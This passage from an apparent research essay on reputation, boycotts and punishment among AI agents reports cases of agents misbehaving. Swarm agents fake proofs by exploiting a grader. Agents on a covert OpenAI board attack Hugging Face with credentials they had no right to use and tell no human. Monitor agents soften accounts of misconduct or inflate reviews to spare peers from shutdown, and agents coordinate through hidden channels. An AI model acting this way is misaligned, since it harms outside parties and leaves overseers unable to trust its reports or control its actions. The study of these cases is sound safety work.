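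An accurate record can still mislead. An agent might do hundreds of small jobs honestly because no single theft was worth losing its future trade. If that trade is worth 90 and a new job lets it steal 150, it would take the money. Its record only shows how it behaved when there was little to steal. The remedy is to limit how much an agent could steal in any one job, which means giving up some of the convenience that trust was supposed to bring.

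### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

Charging newcomers an entry fee can replace treating them badly until they have earned trust. A cheat who wants a new name has to pay the fee again. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude honest agents with little money. Friedman and Resnick consider players who expect to stay for ten periods, where losing a given sum matters only a hundredth as much to some players as to the others. Cheating once gains a player 1, so a fee that deters the rich must be at least 100. A poor player can expect to gain only 10 from joining, and so stays out. Among AI agents, the rich player could be a large company's purchasing system and the poor one a student's first program.

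A deposit that an agent forfeits when caught burdens honest agents less than a fee, because they get it back. With a deposit of 30 and a prize of 80, the share of future trade that a thief who is certain to be caught must lose to be deterred falls from 78 to about 44 per cent. But a newcomer has to lock up three periods' profit before earning anything, and somebody needs the authority to decide when to keep the money. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because people on the internet often distrust central authorities.

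Another option is to tie each agent to an owner who is legally liable for what it does. Deleting the agent then doesn't cancel the owner's debt. This also solves most of the problems with copies and swapped models, because the record follows whoever chose to make the copy or swap. However, honest newcomers lose their anonymity, and an owner with no history may still have to wait to be trusted.

Friedman and Resnick found a way to keep some anonymity. An intermediary checks a person's real identity and issues them only one certificate per market, using a cryptographic method that prevents it from seeing which pseudonym it has certified. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never reads. Because of the limit, the holder can't escape a bad record by returning to the same market under a new pseudonym. In their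 model this restores nearly complete cooperation without a fee. A cheat could still borrow other people's identities, and for AI agents the equivalent might be a supply of shell companies. For the limit to work, owners would also have to run all copies of their agents in a market under one certificate.

### A design on paper: AgentReputation

In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a three-layer system for marketplaces where AI agents fix bugs, write patches and audit software without a central overseer.

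In the *functional layer*, a client posts a task and specifies how to check the result, an agent does the work, and a verifier assesses it. The *reputation services layer* turns each assessment into a record of who did what, how strict the check was, and whether a dispute or penalty followed. It keeps these records on a separate card for each kind of work. A policy engine uses the relevant card to decide which agent gets a job, how much access it receives, and how much collateral it must put up and can lose for poor performance. The *blockchain and storage layer* stores the bulky evidence elsewhere and puts its cryptographic fingerprints on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls, so that an operator can't delete entries unnoticed.

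The paper illustrates this with two invented agents competing to audit a financial program that handles $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, but only automated scanners checked its ten security audits. The second has done far fewer debugging tasks but has passed 85 per cent of 30 security audits under expert review. The separate cards favour the second agent, whereas a single score would probably favour the first.

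This would make it harder to build a record on easy work and then use it to commit a large betrayal, since hundreds of bug fixes would no longer get an agent access to a bank's code. The blockchain is less useful than it sounds, because it preserves false reviews as well as true ones. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that agents and verifiers could collude to approve bad work. They suggest assigning verifiers at random and having others check the results independently, but this would work poorly if most of the verifiers were copies of the agent under review. They leave open how to treat newcomers, and suggest higher stakes, demonstration tasks or a restricted trial period. Their list of open problems doesn't include the case where an agent's model is replaced but its name stays the same.

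The paper describes its system as a conceptual framework, and nobody has tested it. The cards and the policy engine both depend on measuring how strict a check is, but the paper does not yet settle how to do that.

### Whether language-model agents use reputation

Agents built on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can choose partners by reputation if someone sets them up to. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet and tested it in a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing problem and an investment game. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner, scores the partner from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep the connection. It can also gossip about the partner to other agents, who may then revise their opinions and cut ties with that partner.

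Without RepuNet, agents exploited one another and cooperation collapsed in all three settings, but it survived when they used the system. Agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and shut out the exploiters, which is the boycott the theory requires. When the researchers removed any one of RepuNet's components, cooperation fell and sometimes collapsed completely.

This result is encouraging, but the prompts told the agents to form reputations and reconsider their connections, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would do this unasked. Unlike humans, the agents also preferred to pass on good news about others over bad. In a market with a thief, that habit would lower p, the chance that the right partners hear about the theft.

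Models may also differ widely in how they respond to bad treatment. *SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour in small language models, includes a measure of how far an agent's conditional cooperation drops. Qwen3-8B scored above 0.9 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored −0.28. Both scores measure how an agent reacts to its own partner, which ought to be easier than reacting to a stranger's record. If larger models differ as much, the strength of a boycott would depend heavily on which models the bystanders run on.

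*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a less hopeful comparison. It tested six language models in four social dilemmas, first without any help and then with one of four mechanisms: repeated play with the same partner, new partners whose past dealings were visible, a mediator to whom players could delegate their choice, or contracts that let players pay one another for particular actions. In theory, each mechanism can make cooperation rational even for selfish players. Without a mechanism, all the models defected.

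Repetition increased cooperation, but cooperation fell drastically when partners varied, which is when reputation is supposed to help. Contracts and mediation worked best. Players in this experiment couldn't choose their partners, so others could treat an agent with a bad record worse but couldn't exclude it from the market. That makes the experiment a harder test of reputation than RepuNet, and perhaps an unfair one, since a boycott depends mostly on being free to deal with somebody else.

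## What AI agents have done when other agents broke the rules

The experiments on reputation used games that researchers had designed to test cooperation, but in 2026 several large groups of agents saw their peers break rules in settings designed for other purposes. In some cases investigators could read the agents' private reasoning as well as their messages, so they could tell an agent that missed a breach from one that saw it and joined in.

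### A swarm that split over cheating

The best record of agents objecting to rule-breaking comes from Google DeepMind. In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published a case study of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. The researchers wanted to see how a swarm collaborates and had not set out to test for cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

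The conjectures were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. Agents could post on a public bulletin board, message one another privately and read a shared library. The system added every proof its automatic grader accepted to this library. Agents were instructed to submit genuine proofs and warned that any attempt to get round the checks would earn no credit. The first agent to submit an accepted proof permanently claimed that problem.

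In about an hour the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent, prover-theta, got stuck and discovered that the grader let it redefine the symbols in a conjecture. The conjecture kept its wording but became trivially true, so a worthless proof passed. The system put the fake proofs in the library, where agents looking for good techniques found them and worked out the trick. Within 27 minutes the agents had faked proofs for the other 34 problems.

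The technology site tbreak describes four groups in the swarm. Exploiters (9 per cent) spread the cheat and used it widely, while converts (5 per cent) started honestly and cheated later. Whistleblowers made up 24 per cent. The other 62 per cent never noticed the flaw and kept attempting real proofs until no problems were left. So of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 refused to use it and protested, although nobody had asked them to police the others.

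The agents that turned to cheating had understandable reasons. One had feared the penalty in its instructions until it saw its peers' fakes accepted, and then wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another tried to beat the cheats "with math alone" but gave up when they took the problems it was working on. In terms of the earlier condition for honest dealing, the chance of punishment had fallen to almost nothing, and the gain from staying honest was shrinking because every fake removed a problem that an honest agent might have solved.

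Some of the whistleblowers did impressive work. Prover-beta inspected the library, realised that the proofs were fake and told three other agents that they had been "swindled". Prover-rho built a test file to confirm the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems.

None of this saved any of the problems. The complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read during the run, and the agents had no way to delete a fake or penalise its author. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", and recommend giving swarms tools such as graduated sanctions.

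The boycott failed for a different reason. The protesters refused to continue the task, but the cheats needed nothing from them. When an honest agent stopped work, it left more problems for the cheats to take. In the trade model's terms, the cheats gained nothing from dealing with the protesters.

Only credit for mathematics was at stake in this swarm, and the organisers could have corrected the scores later. Such a correction may not be possible elsewhere. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents built with the open-source framework OpenClaw, warns that small conceptual mistakes can grow into irreversible actions when an agent can operate real systems. A protest that came 27 minutes late would help much less in such a case.

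The timings come from a single run. Both press reports say that the same split appeared in other, independent runs, but neither gives the shares. Some of the protest may also have been meant for an audience, since one whistleblower guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems to test for exploitation and alignment.

### A swarm that joined in

Two months earlier, agents at OpenAI had reacted very differently when their peers broke the rules. The main account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of individual agents.

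OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym and intended each to work alone. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises have no solution of the required kind. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, mainly hoping to learn how the exercises were marked.

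Many agents noticed that the attack was wrong, and often wrote in their reasoning that it went beyond anything they had permission to do. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly took part. Participation was about 20 per cent until an agent showed that one way into the company's servers worked, and then it rose steeply. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one agent reasoned. "We should continue."

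Imitation may not have been the main cause, though that remark makes it sound like it was. METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the marking or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. METR did not check the classifications in detail, but they suggest that most agents expected to benefit from the attack themselves.

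Objections were rare and mostly small. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it thought doing so posed "huge ethical risks", but it went on using credentials it had no right to. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the third agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email was apparently the same one that had found the exposed credentials and the first way in.

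METR's search found no agent that told a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few reported problems to the board, as if the other agents were the proper authority. One of these called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in some logs.

The attack ended without any agent stopping it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and METR could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. A week earlier, OpenAI had wiped a previous message board while fixing a security problem, and agents set up a new one within about two days.

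### Rules for members only

The agents on the board could make rules and keep them. They developed conventions for claiming ownership of shared files, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan. When one agent's file disappeared, a teammate with a backup hesitated to restore it because their team had agreed that only the owner would write there. The teammate announced a countdown to give others time to veto the plan, and restored the file when nobody did. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

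Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a riskier plan. When agents began to worry about impersonation, they adopted cryptographic signatures, which let an agent prove that a message came from the same sender as an earlier one. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages.

They also overcame the free-rider problem, which is a reason to doubt that it would hold back a criminal group. METR saw no sign of agents living off the work of others. Many volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercise but would give the rest useful information. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it. Another told it that the result would save hundreds and asked it to honour its commitment, which it apparently did.

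The agents on the board had norms, coordination and some peer pressure, which they used to protect their shared work and keep each other contributing to it, but nothing comparable protected Hugging Face. This resembles the distinction between mutual protection and human protection, except that here the society of agents was itself the offender.

Most of the informed agents in DeepMind's swarm objected to the cheating, while most of those on OpenAI's board joined in. To explain the difference, Paglieri and colleagues emphasise visibility. An open channel carries the cheating but also lets other agents police it, whereas a covert channel removes the mutual visibility that policing needs. This explains why the honest majority outside OpenAI's board, if there was one, could do nothing. It is a less convincing explanation for the agents on the board, who could read one another's messages.

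Who joined the board explains these results better. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how agents in general would behave. DeepMind's library, by contrast, was open to every member of the swarm from the start.

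It probably also mattered who the cheating harmed. Prover-theta and its imitators took problems away from honest agents, which gave those agents a grievance of their own. On OpenAI's board, the victim was an outsider and everyone hoped to share the proceeds. Two cases with different models and tasks can't settle this, but they fit what the theory of mutual protection predicts.

In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, researchers gave agents slightly different goals in a shared body of code, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and some resorted to increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. They were fighting over their own assignments, not enforcing a rule. The experiment therefore shows that agents can act forcefully against peers who get in their way, but gives no reason to expect them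 to do the same on behalf of others. It also shows how much damage an enforcement coalition might do.

OpenAI's agents were also running under unusual conditions, because the company had switched off its usual monitoring and some of its safeguards for the test. *How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the instructions and software normally used with ChatGPT made attacks on outside infrastructure over a hundred times less likely. Krishnan notes that we can't tell from this whether the agents would still have wanted to attack. In a society with many owners, some will run their agents without such safeguards.

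Agents from more than one company have built secret channels. Anderson reports that during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

### What changes an agent's mind

The incidents can't show how much an agent's peers influenced it, because nobody knows what it would have done alone. An experiment at the security company Check Point tried to measure this. Laurmaa describes it in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, which ends by recommending his employer's product for controlling agents, so the results deserve some caution until somebody independent repeats them.

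The test agent belonged to an imaginary finance team. It had to write a report that required a file from a folder it had no permission to open. The correct response was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers had scripted all of these updates, which let them repeat each situation hundreds of times and change only one thing.

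Teammates' attempts to persuade the agent to open the forbidden folder made it less likely to do so. It opened the folder in 33 per cent of runs without any persuasion, 11 per cent when teammates insisted that the ban was no longer in force, 9 per cent when they argued that a quick look would do less harm than delaying three jobs, and 17 per cent when they asked it to return a favour. The agent answered the argument about harm by calling the rule "categorical".

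Watching teammates give in, by contrast, made the agent more likely to break the rule. In these runs the teammates first agreed to respect the ban, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to follow them. In the main series the agent broke the rule in 44 per cent of runs when no teammates reversed, 74 per cent when four did, and 98 per cent when eight of its ten teammates did.

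The researchers had adjusted the task so that the agent started out undecided, which makes any influence easier to see. An agent that opened the folder only once in a thousand runs when alone might hardly change its behavior. They also tested only one model, which Laurmaa doesn't name. In a follow-up, though, messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones.

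Laurmaa suggests that a teammate's reversal after initial agreement looks like new information, while arguing for a violation from the beginning looks like pressure. That is plausible, and up to a point the agent's response would be sensible. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody has lifted the ban. Suppose also that a colleague would open the folder 80 per cent of the time if the ban had been lifted, and 20 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Seeing one colleague open it multiplies the odds by four, which raises the agent's estimate from 20 to 50 per cent. Eight colleagues who decide independently and all open it multiply the odds by 4⁸, or 65,536, and leave almost no doubt. But if the eight are copies that always decide alike, the agent should learn no more from all of them than from one, and the odds still increase only by a factor of four.

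Influence of this kind is hard to detect afterwards. In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, no agent cited a teammate as a reason, and in about 90 per cent of them the agent gave no explanation. A reputation system that recorded each violation would mark down the last agent to give in as much as the first, and its records would not show how the violations had spread.

Rank may matter as well as numbers. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study in which language models played pairs such as managers and employees. Agents in the junior roles were easier to persuade, and they complied more often when a superior asked for something unsafe. This seems to conflict with Check Point's finding that arguments backfired, but Check Point's agent was dealing with equals.

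OpenAI's board also had something like superiors. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments to others. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received their work from it, directly or through intermediaries. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them so deferential. The same training would make an enforcement coalition easier to organise if the coordinator supported enforcing the rules.

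### Ten witnesses or one

In the market example, a thousand observers were no better than one because their failures were correlated. The effect is also large in small groups. If ten peers each miss a breach half the time, independently of one another, all ten miss it in about one case in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). If they share one blind spot, all ten miss it half the time.

Most groups will fall between these extremes, but even a little overlap in how peers react makes it much more likely that all of them miss a breach. Suppose the ten peers react identically in a tenth of cases and independently in the rest. About 5 per cent of breaches are then missed by all ten, more than fifty times as many as if the peers always reacted independently.

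The same problem affects agents that pool their judgements, for example about how far to trust a seller. If n agents are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ, their average judgement is as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. With ρ = 0.5, ten agents are as reliable as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are as reliable as about two.

Agents can fail together because they share a model or because they copy one another. Both causes may have contributed when OpenAI agents took over a public wiki for German-speaking software developers in the early summer of 2026. The agents were taking a timed test of research questions when they discovered that they could write to the wiki, which was about 25 years old, and they used it to help one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, mentions 18,000 posts.

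*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes a group of agents that each lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Yet the agents ended up with shared meeting pages, similar names and standard ways of writing reports. De Marzo and colleagues built three simple models, one for each of these patterns, in which an agent copies whatever it sees. Each model has a single adjustable number, and together they reproduce most of the group's structure. If the models are right, order in a group of agents is poor evidence that any of them has thought about what the group is doing.

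In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) analysed 14,591 saved revisions of the wiki. The agents wrote about their own termination 537 times but never about whether they had permission to do what they were doing. They may have considered the question privately, since the archive contains only what they posted, but anyone reading the wiki would have found no example of an objection to follow.

Lütje is more cautious than De Marzo and colleagues about concluding that agents copy each other. In the site's request log, newcomers that adopted a common label were somewhat more likely to have requested pages containing it beforehand (40.2 per cent against 31.7 per cent). He first took this as a sign that the format had passed from agent to agent, but then withdrew the claim, partly because agents with shared habits might visit the same pages and choose the same labels without copying each other.

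Whether the other agents copy each other or share a blind spot from training, an honest agent can't count them as independent witnesses. Having each agent record its own judgement before seeing anyone else's could help with copying, but a shared blind spot would require using different models.

Copying would do less harm if agents selectively copied peers that had done well. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) tested this in a group search for the best spot on a map. The language-model agents copied one another more often than human participants or conventional search algorithms did. The correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it scored was about 0.9 for two of those algorithms, but only 0.25 for the language models. Much of the language models' copying therefore seems to have been simply moving to where others were.

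Agents on the same model don't always behave alike, though. Every member of DeepMind's swarm had the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, yet some exploited, some blew the whistle and most noticed nothing. The agents had different mathematical personas and had read different parts of the library, which was apparently enough to make them act differently. On OpenAI's board, the agents noticed the breach and then nearly all made the same choice, which a test of how often copies overlook something would not have predicted.

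Anderson thinks the Hugging Face attack should make people more worried that large groups of agents could suddenly start misbehaving, even agents with no lasting bad goal. Something in a shared environment, such as a widely read page or an idea that spreads, could cause them all to do so at once. He recommends that the systems that monitor agents always run on different models, ideally from different families.

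METR's own investigation shows why. The records were so long that its researchers had to delegate much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the attackers. They found that these agents often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the agent that summarised the episode failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR then asked a second agent, running on the same model, to review the episode. It made the account worse by suggesting that the first agent may have made the behaviour sound too alarming, because the other agents on the board had approved it. METR saw no sign that either agent was lying.

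Using a different model for the second opinion would address a shared blind spot, but the monitor would still have to report what it saw. Fortune (2026) describes tests of seven leading models, including ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses. The results suggest that an agent assessing another may inflate its review if a bad one could get the other agent shut down. If models from rival companies share this tendency, mixing them would help a monitoring team notice misconduct but wouldn't make the team much more likely to report it.

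## How many agents could punish one

The whistleblowers in DeepMind's swarm had no tools to stop the cheats. Even with such tools, they would have faced the free-rider problem, because using force takes resources.

### What force means between programs

An agent that joins a boycott withholds only its own business. Force takes away something the offender has or could otherwise use, even if the offender doesn't want to deal with the agents punishing it. Software agents have no bodies to restrain, but they depend on machines, accounts and permissions that somebody else usually controls.

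The mildest form is exclusion from shared services. Agents that buy computing time might all find sellers through one directory. If the operator deletes the thief's entry, even agents that never heard of the theft stop coming across the thief. This one decision replaces thousands of separate refusals, at least until the thief finds another directory.

Seizing a deposit penalizes a thief immediately, so unlike a boycott, it matters even to an impatient one. But the penalty can't exceed the deposit, which someone must have demanded before the theft.

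Revoking access means cancelling the keys and permissions that let the thief use other agents' machines. This can stop a theft in progress, but the enforcers have to find every key.

Shutdown ends the program itself. Only someone who controls the machine it runs on can do this, and a copy on another machine keeps running. Shutdown is the hardest penalty to undo. An operator can restore a directory entry in seconds, but an agent shut down after a false accusation can't get its memory back if nobody saved it.

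All four take little effort when the enforcers already control what the thief depends on. If the thief runs on its own machines with its own keys, a coalition has to block its connections or break in, which takes more effort and may fail.

### Why a community may not pay to protect itself

Suppose each of 100 agents loses 2 units to a rogue agent, and expelling it takes 60 units. The community would save 200 units by spending 60, but an agent acting alone would spend 60 to save only 2. If 50 agents split the 60 equally, each would spend 1.2 and come out 0.8 ahead, while the other 50 would each save 2 without contributing.

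The 50 may not stay together either. If one drops out, the other 49 still gain by going ahead, since each then spends about 1.22 to save 2. Others can leave for the same reason until 31 remain, each spending about 1.94 and barely gaining. With 30, each would spend 2 to save 2 and gain nothing. Agents that foresee this will want to leave early.

A pledge can stop the unravelling. For example, a pledge might take effect only if exactly 50 agents sign, in which case each signer gives up 1.2. An agent that sees 49 other signatures gains a net 0.8 if it signs. If it refuses, the rogue stays and the agent gains nothing. Every signer is in this position. Game theorists call such an agent *pivotal* because its choice alone decides the outcome.

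The pledge has to require an exact number of signers. If it bound any group of 50 or more and 51 agents signed, any one of them could withdraw, save about 1.18 and still see the rogue expelled.

The pledge doesn't settle which agents sign. Half of them will contribute nothing, and every agent would rather be in that half. If all 100 decide at the same moment by tossing a coin, exactly 50 sign only about 8 per cent of the time. If a coordinator asks them one after another, the first 50 can all refuse, knowing that the pledge will then fail unless all of the last 50 sign. That is unfair but gets rid of the rogue. The pledge can also fail because agents expect it to, since an agent that expects only ten others to sign has no reason to add its own signature.

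Somebody also has to make the signers pay. Software helps by holding each signer's 1.2 in an account that releases the money only when the fiftieth signature arrives.

The mediators that Tewolde and colleagues tested resemble this pledge. In their public-goods game, each of three players earns 1.5 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, while a lone defector earns 2. If the mediator's public plan is to cooperate only when all three players delegate to it, a player that refuses lowers its payoff from 1.5 to 1. The models justified most of their decisions at least partly by self-interest, which favors pledges because signers need no other motive. However, this game had no bystanders, and getting three players to agree is much easier than getting 50 out of 100.

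### People who punish at a loss

People often punish free riders without any pledge. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) showed in experiments that such punishment sustains cooperation. In a common version of their design, four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pool. Every token in the pool returns 0.4 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.6 but the group receives 1.6 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24 each.

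When punishment is allowed, players see what the others gave and can then spend tokens to reduce another player's earnings. If each token spent removes three, it takes 4 tokens to cancel the free rider's extra 12. A player who pays all 4 gets 8 back in the next round if the free rider reforms, but would get the same 8 if somebody else paid. In the last round there is nothing to get back, so a purely selfish player would never punish.

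Human players behave differently. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives their average contribution in the final round as 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it. Contributions stay high at the end when punishment is possible, presumably because players expect others to punish low contributions even at a loss to themselves.

People also come to prefer groups that can punish. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, participants chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Many avoided the group with sanctions at first, but by the end about 93 per cent had chosen it.

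However, players can also punish the wrong people. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in 2008 that some players punish those who contribute most, and that this varies between societies. Teo suggests that free riders may do this to take revenge on cooperators who punished them. Where this is common, people are punished for contributing, and the power to punish no longer protects cooperation.

### Making enforcement easier

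The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed to deter free-riding by punishing those who fail to punish. In the example with 100 agents, a bystander avoids a cost of 1.2 by staying out of the coalition. If the others fine it 1.5, joining is the better choice. But somebody must collect the fines. If each fine costs 0.3 to collect, fining 50 bystanders costs 15, and members can again leave that work to one another. The community could also fine members who don't collect, but somebody would have to collect those fines too.

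This regress is less serious than it looks, because the burden of enforcement here falls from 60 to 15 in one step, and nobody has to carry out a threat that everyone believes. Getting started is the hard part, since an agent that begins fining bystanders on its own may face 99 of them. The method can also uphold bad rules. For example, a gang could use it to punish members who refuse to join a robbery.

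Language-model agents can apply the method when told to. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents with assigned strategies reliably identified and punished both defectors and agents that had failed to punish. Because the agents didn't choose these strategies, the experiment tested whether they understood the rule and provides little evidence about whether they would adopt it themselves.

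Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) studied coordinated punishment, in which each punisher loses less as more join. In the example so far, the punishers' total loss stayed at 60 however many agents shared it. But 50 agents that cut off a thief at once might finish sooner and give it less chance to hit back. If this reduced the total loss to 20, each punisher would lose 0.4. A bystander would still do better than a punisher, but by 0.4 instead of 1.2, and a small fine or a slightly better reputation could outweigh that difference.

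Coordinated punishment is hardest to start, because the first agent to act loses the most if no others follow. Agents need to know in advance that enough others will join. A public list of volunteers might give them that assurance, but signing up is easy and some agents will do so without intending to act.

Making punishment easier also makes mistakes more dangerous. Suppose a community has 1,000 honest agents and 10 rogues, and a test flags 90 per cent of the rogues and 5 per cent of the honest agents. The test would flag 9 rogues and 50 honest agents, so expelling every flagged agent would remove more than five honest agents for each rogue.

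Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, is the best-known advocate of *graduated sanctions*, which start mild and become harsher if an offender persists. If the community in the example warned agents at the first flag and expelled them at the second, it would remove about 8 rogues and 2 or 3 honest agents. These numbers assume that the test's errors are independent, but a test that flags an agent's harmless habit as theft will probably flag it again. Graduated sanctions also do little against an agent that plans one large theft, since its only punishment would be a warning.

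A false accusation can start a feud if the accused agent treats the punishment as an attack. Suppose each punishment takes 2 tokens from the punisher and 6 from the target, and provokes another in return with probability q. The expected number of punishments is then 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). A single mistake leads on average to two punishments and the loss of 16 tokens if q is 0.5, or to ten punishments and the loss of 80 tokens if q is 0.9. A ban on retaliation would end the feud but would also protect agents that punish out of malice, which is one reason to let a standing body decide on punishments.

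### Language-model agents with the power to punish

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which groups of 12 agents played a game where a donor can give resources to a partner, who receives double the amount. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how their partner had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived and newcomers based their strategies on those of the survivors, a process that continued for ten generations. In one version, donors could also spend x units to make their partner lose 2x.

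The option to punish made groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents richer on average and groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents much poorer, and changed little for GPT-4o. The Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and the Claude agents in only 0.06 per cent, or about one in 1,700, so the punishments themselves can hardly explain why the Claude groups did better. The threat of punishment may have been enough to help them, but the results also varied widely between the five runs of each model.

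*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) adapted Gürerk's experiment for seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose a group with or without sanctions and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experiment multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. If nobody in that group rewarded or punished anyone, each member earned 52 tokens per round when all contributed fully and 40 when none contributed.

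In this game, agents could deter a member from withholding its contribution by spending only a few tokens. When all seven agents share a group, one that contributes 20 tokens gets back about 4.6, so it gains 15.4 by contributing nothing. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18, which is more than it gained.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free riders (gave 5 or less) | Punishments per reward |
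|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and several of them tended to free-ride. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". But the medium version of o3-mini had no free riders, so the pattern is less uniform than the paper's title suggests. The researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and the high version of o3-mini.

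The last column may matter more for policing. Every model preferred rewards to punishments, while people preferred punishments. A reward in this game only moves a token from one agent to another, and rewarding honest agents doesn't stop a thief that lives by stealing. Llama's agents contributed as much as people did, but this is weak evidence that they would act against a rogue.

When later experiments let agents punish but not reward each other, many used punishment badly. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used the four-player game to test twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on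 punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

These groups had little free-riding for punishment to reduce. Human contributions usually decline when nobody can punish, but the contributions of seven of eleven models rose during the game. Punishment can't improve much on a group that already gives nearly everything, but it can easily make things worse.

Teo's results, from a working draft, are similar. In tests of six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the option to punish lowered final contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Revenge doesn't explain this, because being punished barely changed how likely an agent was to punish in the next round, and at two of the three sizes the pattern appeared in the first round, before any agent had been punished. The absence of revenge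 is mildly encouraging, since feuds depend on it. Teo thinks the agents targeted the most conspicuous contributor. The largest model did target low contributors, but contributions still fell slightly.

*Bias Cascade* (2026) includes an exception, a public-goods simulation in which punishment worked as it does among people. After some initial punishment, contributions stayed higher than in the group without it, and the agents didn't need to punish again. Most of the models in these experiments are much weaker than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Stronger models may aim their punishments better, but they may also free-ride more skilfully.

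### Whether agents would vote for penalties

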